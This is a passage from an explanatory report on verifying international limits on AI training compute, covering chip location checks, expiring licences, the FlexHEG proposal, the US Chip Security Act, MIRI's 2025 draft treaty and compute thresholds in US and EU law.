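Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and deploy the external recording hardware in as little as several months of focused work. A crash programme for a small number of key data centres might take about a year, and a stronger system covering more chips might take one to three years. New features inside AI chips would take several years to spread because owners would have to buy new chips.

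These estimates depend on the neutral data centre. Harack and colleagues say that construction could plausibly begin immediately, but that it is not yet clear whether such a facility is possible. Few institutions, if any, can withstand a sustained attack by the most capable states, and this building would contain the secrets of at least two of them. The timetable is best read as what might happen if governments made a serious effort and the security problems proved solvable.

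Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They set no date, but they recommend building prototypes and trying them in pilot programmes, then having top security experts attack them, and only then starting mass production.

They would rather add devices to existing chips than replace the chips because replacement would cost far more. Four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. External devices would avoid that cost, although fitting one to every chip would still mean making and installing millions of them. Fitting one to each server rack would be far cheaper but less precise. Research budgets are tiny by comparison. They report $4.1 million in 2024 for work on one type of external guard device, with another $2 million to $10 million expected in 2025 for hardware checks in general.

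### What researchers have built since

At least one part of the scheme, confidential computing, had already been tried on a small scale when the reports came out. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. They used confidential computing to run safety tests on an AI model while keeping the sensitive material secret. But all the participants wanted the pilot to succeed, so it provides little evidence of how well the technology would resist a hostile state.

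Since then, some of the most concrete work has been on the network device. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) specify in detail a "Secure Gateway Device" that would hash everything entering or leaving a data centre. They designed it for sites with around 100,000 AI chips or more.

Even if the content of messages is hashed, an owner could smuggle information out in the header of each packet of internet data, which has fields that the sender can fill in freely, or in the gaps between packets. The gateway would overwrite those fields with random numbers and change the timing. Both sides would help generate the numbers through a digital version of a coin flip, so neither could choose them.

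The harder problem is that neither government would trust a processor the other had supplied. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, who concluded that no single technique can adequately show that a highly capable adversary has not sabotaged a chip. The gateway avoids the need for a processor that both sides trust by using optical splitters, simple components that divide a beam of light between two fibres. The owner can see everything sent to the verifier and confirm that it contains only hashes, but cannot interfere with what the verifier receives.

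Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device would make it hard to get a finished model out of the building, because models are large. At two bytes per parameter, the largest Llama 3 model fills about 810 gigabytes. If an owner found a hidden channel that leaked one kilobyte a second, sending that model through it would take about 26 years. The device would not stop the owner from training a model secretly or using it inside the site, and the design assumes that someone is guarding the building against secret cables and radios. Cankaya and colleagues plan to describe taps for the traffic inside the data centre in later work.

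Other pieces have reached the experimental stage, including the power-meter tests and the exact repetition of training steps described earlier. The neutral data centre, which much of the Oxford plan depends on, still appears to be only a proposal.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates ordinary inspections as ready to use now, although they take a lot of labour and do not provide continuous monitoring. It also quotes Brundage and colleagues, who had earlier called the most demanding kind of audit "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Such an audit includes short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and constant monitoring for deception.

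*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that governments start with an easier problem, enforcing export controls, to try out methods that a wider AI agreement might need later. For example, an auditor could direct a live video tour of a foreign data centre to confirm that restricted chips are where the buyer said they would be. The paper rates such tours as relatively established but relatively invasive, so even a simple check on location conflicts with secrecy.

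Much of this research also leaves out the graphics chips in gaming computers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, covers only specialised AI chips. It leaves for later research the question of whether consumer chips could be used for violations. Harack and colleagues had already warned that the most powerful consumer chips are nearly as capable as the specialised ones. A treaty would have to cover these consumer chips or ensure that their makers limit what they can do.

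## Checks built into AI chips, and the US Chip Security Act

The recording devices and sensors in those plans monitor AI chips from outside. Engineers could also build checks into the chips, so that the checks would move with the hardware. Researchers call these checks hardware-enabled mechanisms. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several that were discussed at a 2024 workshop. Some only report on a chip, while others can stop it from working.

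Most of these mechanisms rely on a secret key that the manufacturer stores in each chip. The chip uses the key to sign messages, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the message came from that chip, unless someone has extracted the key.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A location check measures how quickly a chip replies. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways. So:

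maximum distance = 300 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply within 1 millisecond puts the chip at most 150 km away.

Suppose an exporter has declared that a chip is going to a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, just across the water from a landmark in Singapore. If the chip replies to the landmark within 4 milliseconds, it is no more than 600 km from Singapore, which rules out China. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 17 milliseconds.

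A slow reply proves much less, because light travels through glass fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables rarely run straight, and network equipment adds delay. A 40-millisecond reply could come from Shenzhen or from a Johor data centre with a poor connection, so it is only a reason to investigate further.

A verifier could draw a smaller circle by assuming typical network speeds, but that would make cheating easier. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that owners could shorten the delay with fast private fibre lines, and that anyone who took over a landmark could fake the measurements. An owner who extracted a chip's key could have another device near the landmark reply in the chip's place. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, say that stronger physical protection for the key would make location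 checks much more trustworthy. They expect most checks to identify only the country.

Several landmarks can narrow the area, because the chip must be inside every landmark's circle. In a test described in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), timings from servers around the world ruled out 9 of 11 false data-centre locations and accepted the true one.

The method is cheap. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* cites estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. Researchers have built a rudimentary version for the H100. Nvidia is developing its own software, which estimates a chip's location from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers and will reportedly appear first on its newer Blackwell chips. The software would be optional, so honest owners could show that they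 still have their chips, but smugglers would presumably leave it off.

No signal can locate a chip in a crate or a warehouse. In a simpler check that would also work for stored chips, the verifier picks a serial number at random and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby US embassy. Data centres already replace faulty chips, about nine a year for every 2,000 in one study, so a few extra requests would cause little disruption.

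Location checks would help maintain the chip register that Shavit's inspections need to enforce a cap on training. They provide no evidence of what a chip is computing, so they would not reveal whether a chip at the right address was taking part in a forbidden run.

### Licences that expire

A regulator could also require chips to have a licence to operate. The regulator would sign a licence for a particular chip. The chip would check the signature, confirm that the licence is unused, and run until the licence expires. An off switch would be less reliable because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block a signal to stop, as Petrie and colleagues point out. If the owner blocked messages to a chip that needs a licence, it would receive no new licences and would stop when its current one expired.

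*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes adding a licence check to existing chips through a firmware update, potentially within a year. The chips would have to reject unapproved firmware, block downgrades to older versions that lack the licence check, and keep a protected record of used licences. An owner might still defeat these protections, but that could require expensive equipment and be hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

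If licences last 30 days, the regulator has two chances to refuse renewal during a 90-day training run. But it first has to learn about the run, and the licence shows only that it allowed the chips to operate. The developer could have claimed they were just answering users' requests. Enforcing a training limit through licences therefore depends on evidence from other checks.

### Limits on links between chips

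Large training runs need thousands of chips that exchange data very quickly. O'Gara and colleagues describe encrypted links that would show which chips belong to a group and could limit how many can join. Connections to chips outside the group would be too slow for the group to become part of a larger one.

In the simplest training method, chips share a full set of adjustments to the model after every step. For the largest Llama 3 model, each set is about 810 gigabytes. Sending one set over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take 1.8 hours, and training involves many steps.

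The number of chips in a group sets a ceiling on its training compute. If the limit were 256 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, a group running for a year at 40% utilisation could perform about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about a twelfth of the compute used to train Llama 3. The verifier can calculate this ceiling without seeing any data or code, but does not learn what the chips were used for.

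The ceiling applies to one group over one year. An owner could train for longer, and developers can reduce the traffic between groups by compressing the adjustments or sharing them less often. This is why Harack and colleagues thought limits on connections could discourage large runs but probably not ban them.

### Flexible guarantees: the FlexHEG proposal

None of these checks measures how much computation went into a model. Petrie and colleagues propose a system called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), which would measure this and could also perform the other three checks.

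Each AI chip, or small group of chips, would sit in a sealed case with a second processor called the guarantee processor. All data going in or out would pass through this processor, which could read, encrypt and sign it. If somebody tried to open the case, sensors would trigger the erasure of the secret keys. The owner or a regulator could also have the case blow tiny fuses inside the chip, destroying it.

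The guarantee processors would count operations by attaching a signed receipt to each intermediate result. Suppose three chips contribute 2 × 10^20, 3 × 10^20 and 4 × 10^20 FLOP to part of a model. The next processor adds these up and issues a receipt for 9 × 10^20 FLOP. At the end of training, the owner can give the verifier a single statement, such as "this model took less than 10^25 FLOP", and keep the details private. The system has to track where each contribution came from to avoid counting some operations twice.

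Receipts could also make the accounting of chip-hours more precise. The guarantee processors would record idle time as well as work, so they would leave much less computing unexplained than outside inspection would. The processors could enforce a cap by blocking any operation that would take a training run over it.

The design is flexible because authorised parties could change the rules through software updates. Chips might stop working if their owners missed an update. Petrie and colleagues suggest an update every three months as an example.

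FlexHEG cannot stop people from using chips that lack it. Once a model leaves the protected chips, its owner could train it further elsewhere. A developer could also train several models separately, each below the cap, and combine them into a larger system, as in a mixture of experts. Petrie and colleagues think a cautious cap would partly make up for this, since systems built from smaller parts should perform worse. Also, no chip can detect whether its owner is looking for software flaws to fix them or to exploit them.

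Dalrymple, one of the report's authors, originally proposed that the chips enforce agreed rules without revealing their location or activity to any authority. Petrie and colleagues now consider this probably infeasible, at least at first. Early versions would need occasional inspections, and therefore a register of chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest it would take three to five years to put such functions directly into AI chips.

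### The Chip Security Act

Location checks have come closer to becoming law than any of the other mechanisms, because the United States wanted to stop smuggling. It restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have sent large numbers there through other countries. In May 2025, members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in Congress. The Senate version would have required exported chips to have built-in location verification within 180 days, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *Chip Security Act*. It would also have required exporters to report promptly if they learned that a chip had moved or been tampered with.

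Later drafts were looser. A July 2025 redraft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), extended the deadline to one year. The March 2026 version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), requires a mechanism that can reliably show whether somebody has illegally diverted a chip. The Commerce Department could choose signal-delay checks or periodic on-site audits, so under wording like this the law could take effect without any chip reporting its location. The text that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June kept the one-year deadline and the focus on diversion.

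Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so owners could prepare for them. A recent criminal case supports the concern. US prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers with copied serial-number stickers to fool inspectors, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Such a replica could not sign a random number sent by a landmark server, though it might fool someone checking labels.

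The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after that indictment, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported. Supporters then sought to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. On 9 December, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House's final version included the Chip Security Act and that Congress was on track to pass the package within days.

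### The chip industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia staff had privately told him that the tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The H100 prototype and Nvidia's own software also make "infeasible" hard to defend. "Untested" is a fairer criticism, because a working prototype does not show that the check would withstand organised smugglers.

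Another trade group, the Information Technology Industry Council, argued that this bill and two related ones could make American companies less competitive and complicate export policy. A former congressional staff member described Nvidia as the biggest opponent of the Chip Security Act, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026).

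Nvidia's position on smuggling has since changed. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion." On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed smuggling was happening, as *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) recounts.

Supporters also make a commercial case for the bill. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, argues that without location checks the government must choose between blocking many legitimate sales and allowing large-scale smuggling. If officials could see where chips ended up, they could approve more exports.

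### China and the alleged back doors

China's government treated possible tracking of chips as a security threat. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, its internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with US export limits. The regulator pointed to calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

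The regulator's complaint combined two functions, tracking and remote shutdown. A chip that signs a random number reveals its rough location to the landmark's operator but gives the operator no control over the chip. With an expiring licence, the issuer can shut the chip down by refusing to renew. But a Chinese buyer who cannot inspect the firmware has no easy way to confirm that a chip allows only tracking, or that a later update will not add remote shutdown.

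Beijing objected again in July 2026, when US lawmakers moved to put the Chip Security Act and the two related bills into the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). One of the related bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Location checks would make such a ban easier to enforce.

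### What rivals would need to trust the checks

The Chip Security Act would give the United States information about chips abroad, but it would tell China nothing about chips in American data centres, because it covers only exports and movements within foreign countries. China could comply perfectly and still not know whether an American company was training a model above an agreed cap. Because the United States would control the checks and apply them only to chips in other countries, the Act is an export control, even if a treaty would use the same technology.

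Joint verification would have to cover both countries' chips, including those China makes itself. Each side would also need to know that the hardware did only what the agreement allowed. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests publishing the design of the guarantee processor and comparing it with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses a jointly developed design, oversight of the factories, and the need to manage existing chips that lack the guarantees.

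Control would have to be shared too. Chips could accept location checks from several countries' landmarks, and any rule change could require both governments' signatures. Licences are harder to share. If either government could issue one alone, it could secretly license its own forbidden run, and Petrie and colleagues note that it is difficult to prove a licence was never issued. If both had to sign, either could shut down the other's data centres by refusing. Petrie and colleagues suggest always allowing small groups of chips to operate, although engineers could not reliably fix a mistake in that guarantee later. Alternatively, the chips could report but never block anything, which would leave enforcement to governments.

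Even with shared control, a country that can make its own chips could gradually leave by producing some without the guarantees. In a simple model, Petrie and colleagues find that an agreement could still last if quick detection keeps a defector's chance of winning the race to 75% or less, a race carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning is less than 1.5 times as good as keeping the agreement. As a rough calculation, if keeping the agreement is worth 1 and defeat or catastrophe is worth 0, defecting at those limits is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, which is almost the same as keeping the agreement.

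Petrie and colleagues hope that export controls will create demand for secure chips, which governments could later adapt for an international agreement. That demand would pay for much of the engineering. But the H20 dispute suggests that by the time the United States offered the technology as a shared safeguard, China would already see it as a tool for enforcing restrictions on China.

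## A draft treaty that caps training: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025 text

Checks on chips and data centres are useful to rival governments only once they have agreed on a limit. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a complete draft of such an agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with 15 articles and a commentary. They work at MIRI, which also produced the 2024 verification report, and Scher worked on both.

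The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody can tell beforehand which training run would produce such a system, the treaty treats any unauthorised run above its limits as an attempt to build one. The halt could last for decades, but people could keep using existing models.

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, so each would have a veto. Inspectors and technical staff would work for a separate Coalition Technical Body. Its director could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, might not be able to sign. It already accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation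 Treaty, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

### What the treaty would require of three training runs

The draft sets three compute thresholds:

- Above 10^22 FLOP, a developer needs permission and accepts monitoring.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal.
- For models that existed before the treaty, further training above 10^23 FLOP is illegal.

An operation on 8-bit numbers counts in full, so developers cannot halve their total by switching to a shorter number format.

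Training OPEN-1B, the exactly repeatable model described earlier, took roughly 4 × 10^21 FLOP. A run of that size falls below every threshold in the treaty, so its developer would not have to report it. The run would take about three days on 16 H100 chips, the most that anyone could keep outside monitored sites.

By the usual rule of thumb, training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12), or 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which puts it in the monitored band. Before starting, the developer must report the expected compute and give the technical body supervised access to all the code and training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and either can demand changes. They also check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the model, and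 can pause this run or a whole class of runs if it sees worrying abilities.

This is much more intrusive than Shavit's scheme, in which the verifier would see only hashes and a pass or fail result. Inspectors may not take data away, but the technical body must pass everything it learns to both the American and the Chinese government. Scher and colleagues accept that secrets might leak. The list of approved techniques limits the damage somewhat, since developers restricted to known methods have fewer valuable methods to lose, but private training data would still be at risk.

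The treaty would ban training runs as large as those for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, and Llama 3. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the cap, and Llama 3 took 38 times the cap. The technical body could make exceptions for uses it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, unless the United States or China objected.

By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many of these models are available for anyone to download, so the treaty restricts only how much people may change them. For the largest Llama 3 model, 10^23 FLOP would be enough to train on about 41 billion more tokens, less than 0.3% of the number used in its original training. The definitions count compute separately for each training run, so inspectors would also need a rule against splitting a model's training into many small runs.

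### Moving the chips into monitored sites

Within 120 days, each country would have to locate every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their existing owners. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely.

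Governments would update their chip registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, which would stop owners from reporting good chips as scrap. The technical body would also track new chips from the factory. If inspectors could not determine what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. Military sites could have fewer foreign visitors and more automated checks.

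Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips because such a cluster would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, assuming 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation. The same cluster would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, so the chip limit makes the ban much harder to evade than the permission rule. Someone with 16 unmonitored H100s could secretly train the 7-billion-parameter model in about two months.

### Finding undeclared chips and data centres

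A government that wants to cheat will leave its secret cluster off the register. To find it, investigators would first compare the declarations with several years of sales records from chip makers, server companies and distributors. Even a classified project probably bought its chips through a traceable seller at some point. Smuggled chips are harder to trace, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably already brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. Domestic police could watch the repair trade and pose as buyers or sellers.

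Satellites can pick out a site with more than 10,000 H100s from its size, its electrical substation and its heat. Burying the site's power lines would take a long time, and satellites could see the digging. Inspectors would visit aluminium smelters and desalination plants, whose heavy power use could disguise a data centre. Investigators would also interview people who build and maintain data centres, such as cooling technicians.

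The largest clusters are the easiest to find and the quickest to break the cap, so the search would begin with them:

| Cluster size (H100s) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Target for registering such clusters | Use of satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | High |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Limited |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | None |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | None |

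The last target conflicts with the treaty's 120-day deadline for every cluster above the limit. Honest governments might miss that deadline and would then be hard to tell from governments that were hiding something.

Clusters in the middle of the table are a worry because a state could probably hide a site with 5,000 H100s, according to Scher and Thiergart's 2024 verification report. The site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and about 500 data centres worldwide already had a capacity above 10 megawatts. More than 80% of the power used by data centres went to work other than AI, so a power reading alone would raise many false alarms. A determined state could link 20 of these 5,000-chip sites into a cluster of 100,000 chips, even if that made training 30% more expensive.

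A low cap makes these hidden sites more dangerous. At the chip speeds assumed in the treaty, a site with 5,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in 2.3 days and repeat Llama 3's training run in about three months. Tracking new chips from the factory, the method Scher and Thiergart prefer, would not reveal chips smuggled before the treaty began. Those chips would matter less as they wore out and fell behind newer ones, but that would take years.

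If intelligence points to a particular building, the council can order a challenge inspection. The host country must open the site within 24 hours, and inspectors may meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving it. A country can face at most 20 such inspections a year. But the council acts by consensus, so China or the United States could veto an inspection on its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, but the other side could learn more only through its own spies.

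### How far its authors trust it

Scher and colleagues believed the treaty would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it in late 2025. They call their numbers best guesses. They also point out that the many precedents they cite, from naval treaties to chemical weapons inspections, show that governments can agree to such measures but do not show that the measures would work for AI.

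Their confidence depends on how developers make AI. The treaty controls training and mostly does not restrict how people use finished models. If existing models could do much of the research needed for superintelligence, inspectors would also have to monitor their use, which is harder and more invasive. Scher and colleagues thought that models available in August 2025 could not obviously do this, but models have improved a lot since then.

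More capable AI could also help a cheater break the checks. Scher and Thiergart note that very few organisations can now mount an attack on the scale of 1,000 skilled people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. If AI could do the work of those people, such attacks might become common. Inspectors could use AI to improve their defences too, but they could not quickly replace security features built into millions of chips.

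The greatest obstacle is political. Scher and colleagues say that neither the US nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign. They outline gradual steps, starting with joint declarations and confidential reports about powerful systems, then advance notice of large training runs, and later a cap. They expect leaders to act once they understand the danger, but give little evidence for this.

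### The ban on research

The treaty would restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train across many small sites, and better AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this research to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Governments could not fund prohibited research or let anyone teach or publish it. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

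Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but defend it here because a cap on compute would gradually lose its effect if the compute needed for a given ability kept falling by about two-thirds a year. A breakthrough could weaken the cap much faster, with little warning. Eventually inspectors might have to monitor ordinary computers, which the researchers consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

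To enforce the ban, officials would interview researchers and track where they work, and the United States and China would place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Officials could also check declared training runs against the list of approved techniques, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

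This kind of enforcement would work best against large companies, which need thousands of chips and are already subject to the cap. A small group looking for a training method that needs few chips would be much harder to catch, and its research is the kind most likely to defeat the treaty. Scher and colleagues concede that such a project might involve only a few people with ordinary hardware. A ban on publishing would still slow the group down, since it could no longer build on a steady supply of other people's results.

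The ban would also face legal challenges. Since 1946, American law has treated some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. Courts have not settled whether this violates the constitutional right to free speech, because the government dropped its 1979 case against the magazine *The Progressive* before the Supreme Court could rule.

Another objection is that tracking researchers and chips would give governments powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues answer that a race to superintelligence could leave the most powerful technology in history under the control of one to ten people. That comparison favours the treaty only if superintelligence is a realistic prospect, since otherwise the new powers would bring a risk of abuse with little benefit.

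### Is the cap too low, or too high?

A cap of 10^24 FLOP would ban training runs far smaller than those of leading developers, including many that would have produced useful and harmless models. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They set the cap low to leave a margin for better training methods and because setting it too high could be an irreversible mistake. Arms treaties have also set limits below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the major powers to scrap dozens of warships.

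The draft treaty's cap is not unusually strict for a proposed treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed other proposals and found thresholds between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP, although some of these would trigger regulation rather than a ban.

The case for a low cap depends mostly on the size of the risk. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify giving up the benefits of better AI. Someone who puts the chance at one in 10,000 could accept every technical step in their argument and still reject the cap.

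Another criticism is that the treaty is too lenient because it lets countries keep their chips. A government could expel the inspectors and start a forbidden run, hoping to finish before anyone could stop it, which arms-control experts call breakout. At the speeds in the table, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in less than 12 days. The researchers estimate that destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them could extend the time a breakout takes to a decade or more, but people would lose the use of existing AI. Scher and colleagues chose to let countries keep their chips and to rely on other governments to notice a breakout and respond in time.

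### Countries that refuse to join

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pact binding only the United States and China might gain a couple of years. In a later reply to critics, MIRI describes other ways outsiders could weaken the treaty. Researchers might move abroad, companies inside the coalition might secretly send work there, and foreign firms without the same restrictions could undercut those that comply.

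The draft treaty would deal with countries that don't join mainly by denying them chips. Most AI chips depend on a few firms, including ASML of the Netherlands, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. MIRI thinks that if the countries that host these firms joined, no outsider could make state-of-the-art AI chips, and the chips outsiders already had would wear out. Members would get access to the coalition's computing power, and rich members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Outsiders could face sanctions and bans on selling their AI services to members.

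If all this failed, a member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could take what the treaty calls Protective Actions, which range from sabotaging computers to bombing a data centre. Force would be a last resort. The member would not need the council's permission, but the council would review the action later. Under the consensus rule, it could not condemn the United States or China without that country's agreement.

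Members would promise not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression, but that promise would not bind countries outside the treaty, and a nuclear-armed one could retaliate. The clause is more credible against a small state with one hidden data centre than against the two powers that lead the coalition.

MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can put pressure on countries that seek dangerous technology, but North Korea built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived several such failures, whereas Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone. By that standard, an AI treaty with a similar record would not be good enough. MIRI admits that a pause without worldwide coverage cannot fully remove the risk, but argues that it would still make a forbidden project slower and easier to detect.

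### Large runs under audit: the conditional treaty

Scholefield and colleagues proposed a less restrictive treaty in March 2025. It would also need both the United States and China to join and would ideally cover military AI, but it would allow training runs of any size as long as the model kept passing audits.

Their treaty includes a compute threshold but leaves government AI safety institutes to choose and revise the number. The institutes would test any model above the threshold at agreed points during training, with access to the model's inner workings. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government responsible would have to pause the work. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management, and cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers used. Another run like DeepSeek-V3's could therefore go ahead, under supervision if it was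 above the threshold.

Governments might find this easier to accept, and developers could start some of the audits without waiting for a treaty. But it depends much more on the tests. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that the science of testing is immature, and they quote the UK institute's view that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. Work on a dangerous model that passed the tests could continue, whereas MIRI's treaty would prohibit anyone from training it at that scale.

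The United States and China would also have to trust each other's testers, because an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. China had no official AI safety institute when the proposal appeared, although several Chinese organisations did similar work. The pause rule would be hard to verify too. An inspector can check whether a training run exceeded a numerical limit, but two governments could look at the same test results and honestly disagree about whether a risk was acceptable.

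### Chips in return for safeguards: Belfield's two institutions

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes using access to chips to persuade countries to regulate AI. Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, modelled the plan on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

A new International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor compliance and help countries share the benefits of AI. It would aim to promote advanced AI and make it safer, so it would have no fixed cap on training. It would grow out of cooperation between national safety institutes and begin by checking what companies had published, with inspections of data centres coming last. Belfield points out that the IAEA agreed its model rules for inspections only in the early 1970s, 13 years after its founding.

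Members of a separate Secure Chips Agreement would enforce the agency's standards by exporting large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that met those standards. A country that lost access could regain it by complying. Because chips become outdated quickly, a country could not stock up once and then ignore the rules. A register of chips could begin with reports from just six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC.

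Critics objected that nobody can inspect software the way they can inspect uranium. Belfield replied that by 2030 the largest runs might need tens of millions of H100s and 5 gigawatts of power. He assumes that developers will keep needing more compute for better AI, and acknowledges that large improvements in algorithms, or in training across distant sites, would make the plan much less attractive. MIRI's treaty has the same weakness, but it is at least meant to stop research into such improvements.

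Belfield expected the agency to start with the United States and its allies, without China. That would make it easier to set up, and existing export controls on chips would give it immediate leverage. He acknowledged that the chip agreement might antagonise Beijing and encourage smuggling and Chinese efforts to build a rival chip industry. Unlike the export controls, though, it would offer China a way to regain access to the chips. Until China joined, neither side would have a right to inspect the other's data centres.

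## Compute thresholds and proposed bans in American and European law

No government has signed a treaty like these, but several have written compute thresholds into their own rules. The thresholds determine which developers must report on their models or test them, and none limits how much compute developers may use. In the United States, advisers and legislators have also proposed caps, pauses and bans, but none has become law.

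### The US executive order of 2023

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government if they planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to describe how they protected the model's weights from theft and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry.

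The order also required the owner of any computing cluster with a top speed of at least 10^20 operations per second to report its location and size. That speed takes about 100,000 H100s, which at 40% utilisation would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days. The owner of a cluster half that size did not have to report it, although it could complete the same run in only two months. The requirement would therefore have been little help in catching a developer who lied.

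The Commerce Department collected the reports but had no inspectors to check them. In September 2024 it proposed making them quarterly but never finalized the rule. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The largest training runs probably did not pass 10^26 FLOP until that year, so the main threshold may never have applied to a finished model.

### The European Union's AI Act

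The AI Act uses a threshold ten times lower. If a general-purpose model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, the law presumes that it poses a "systemic risk", meaning that it could cause serious harm across the European market. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can then argue that its model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if the model seems capable enough. The Act thus uses compute much as Heim and Koessler recommend, as a first filter.

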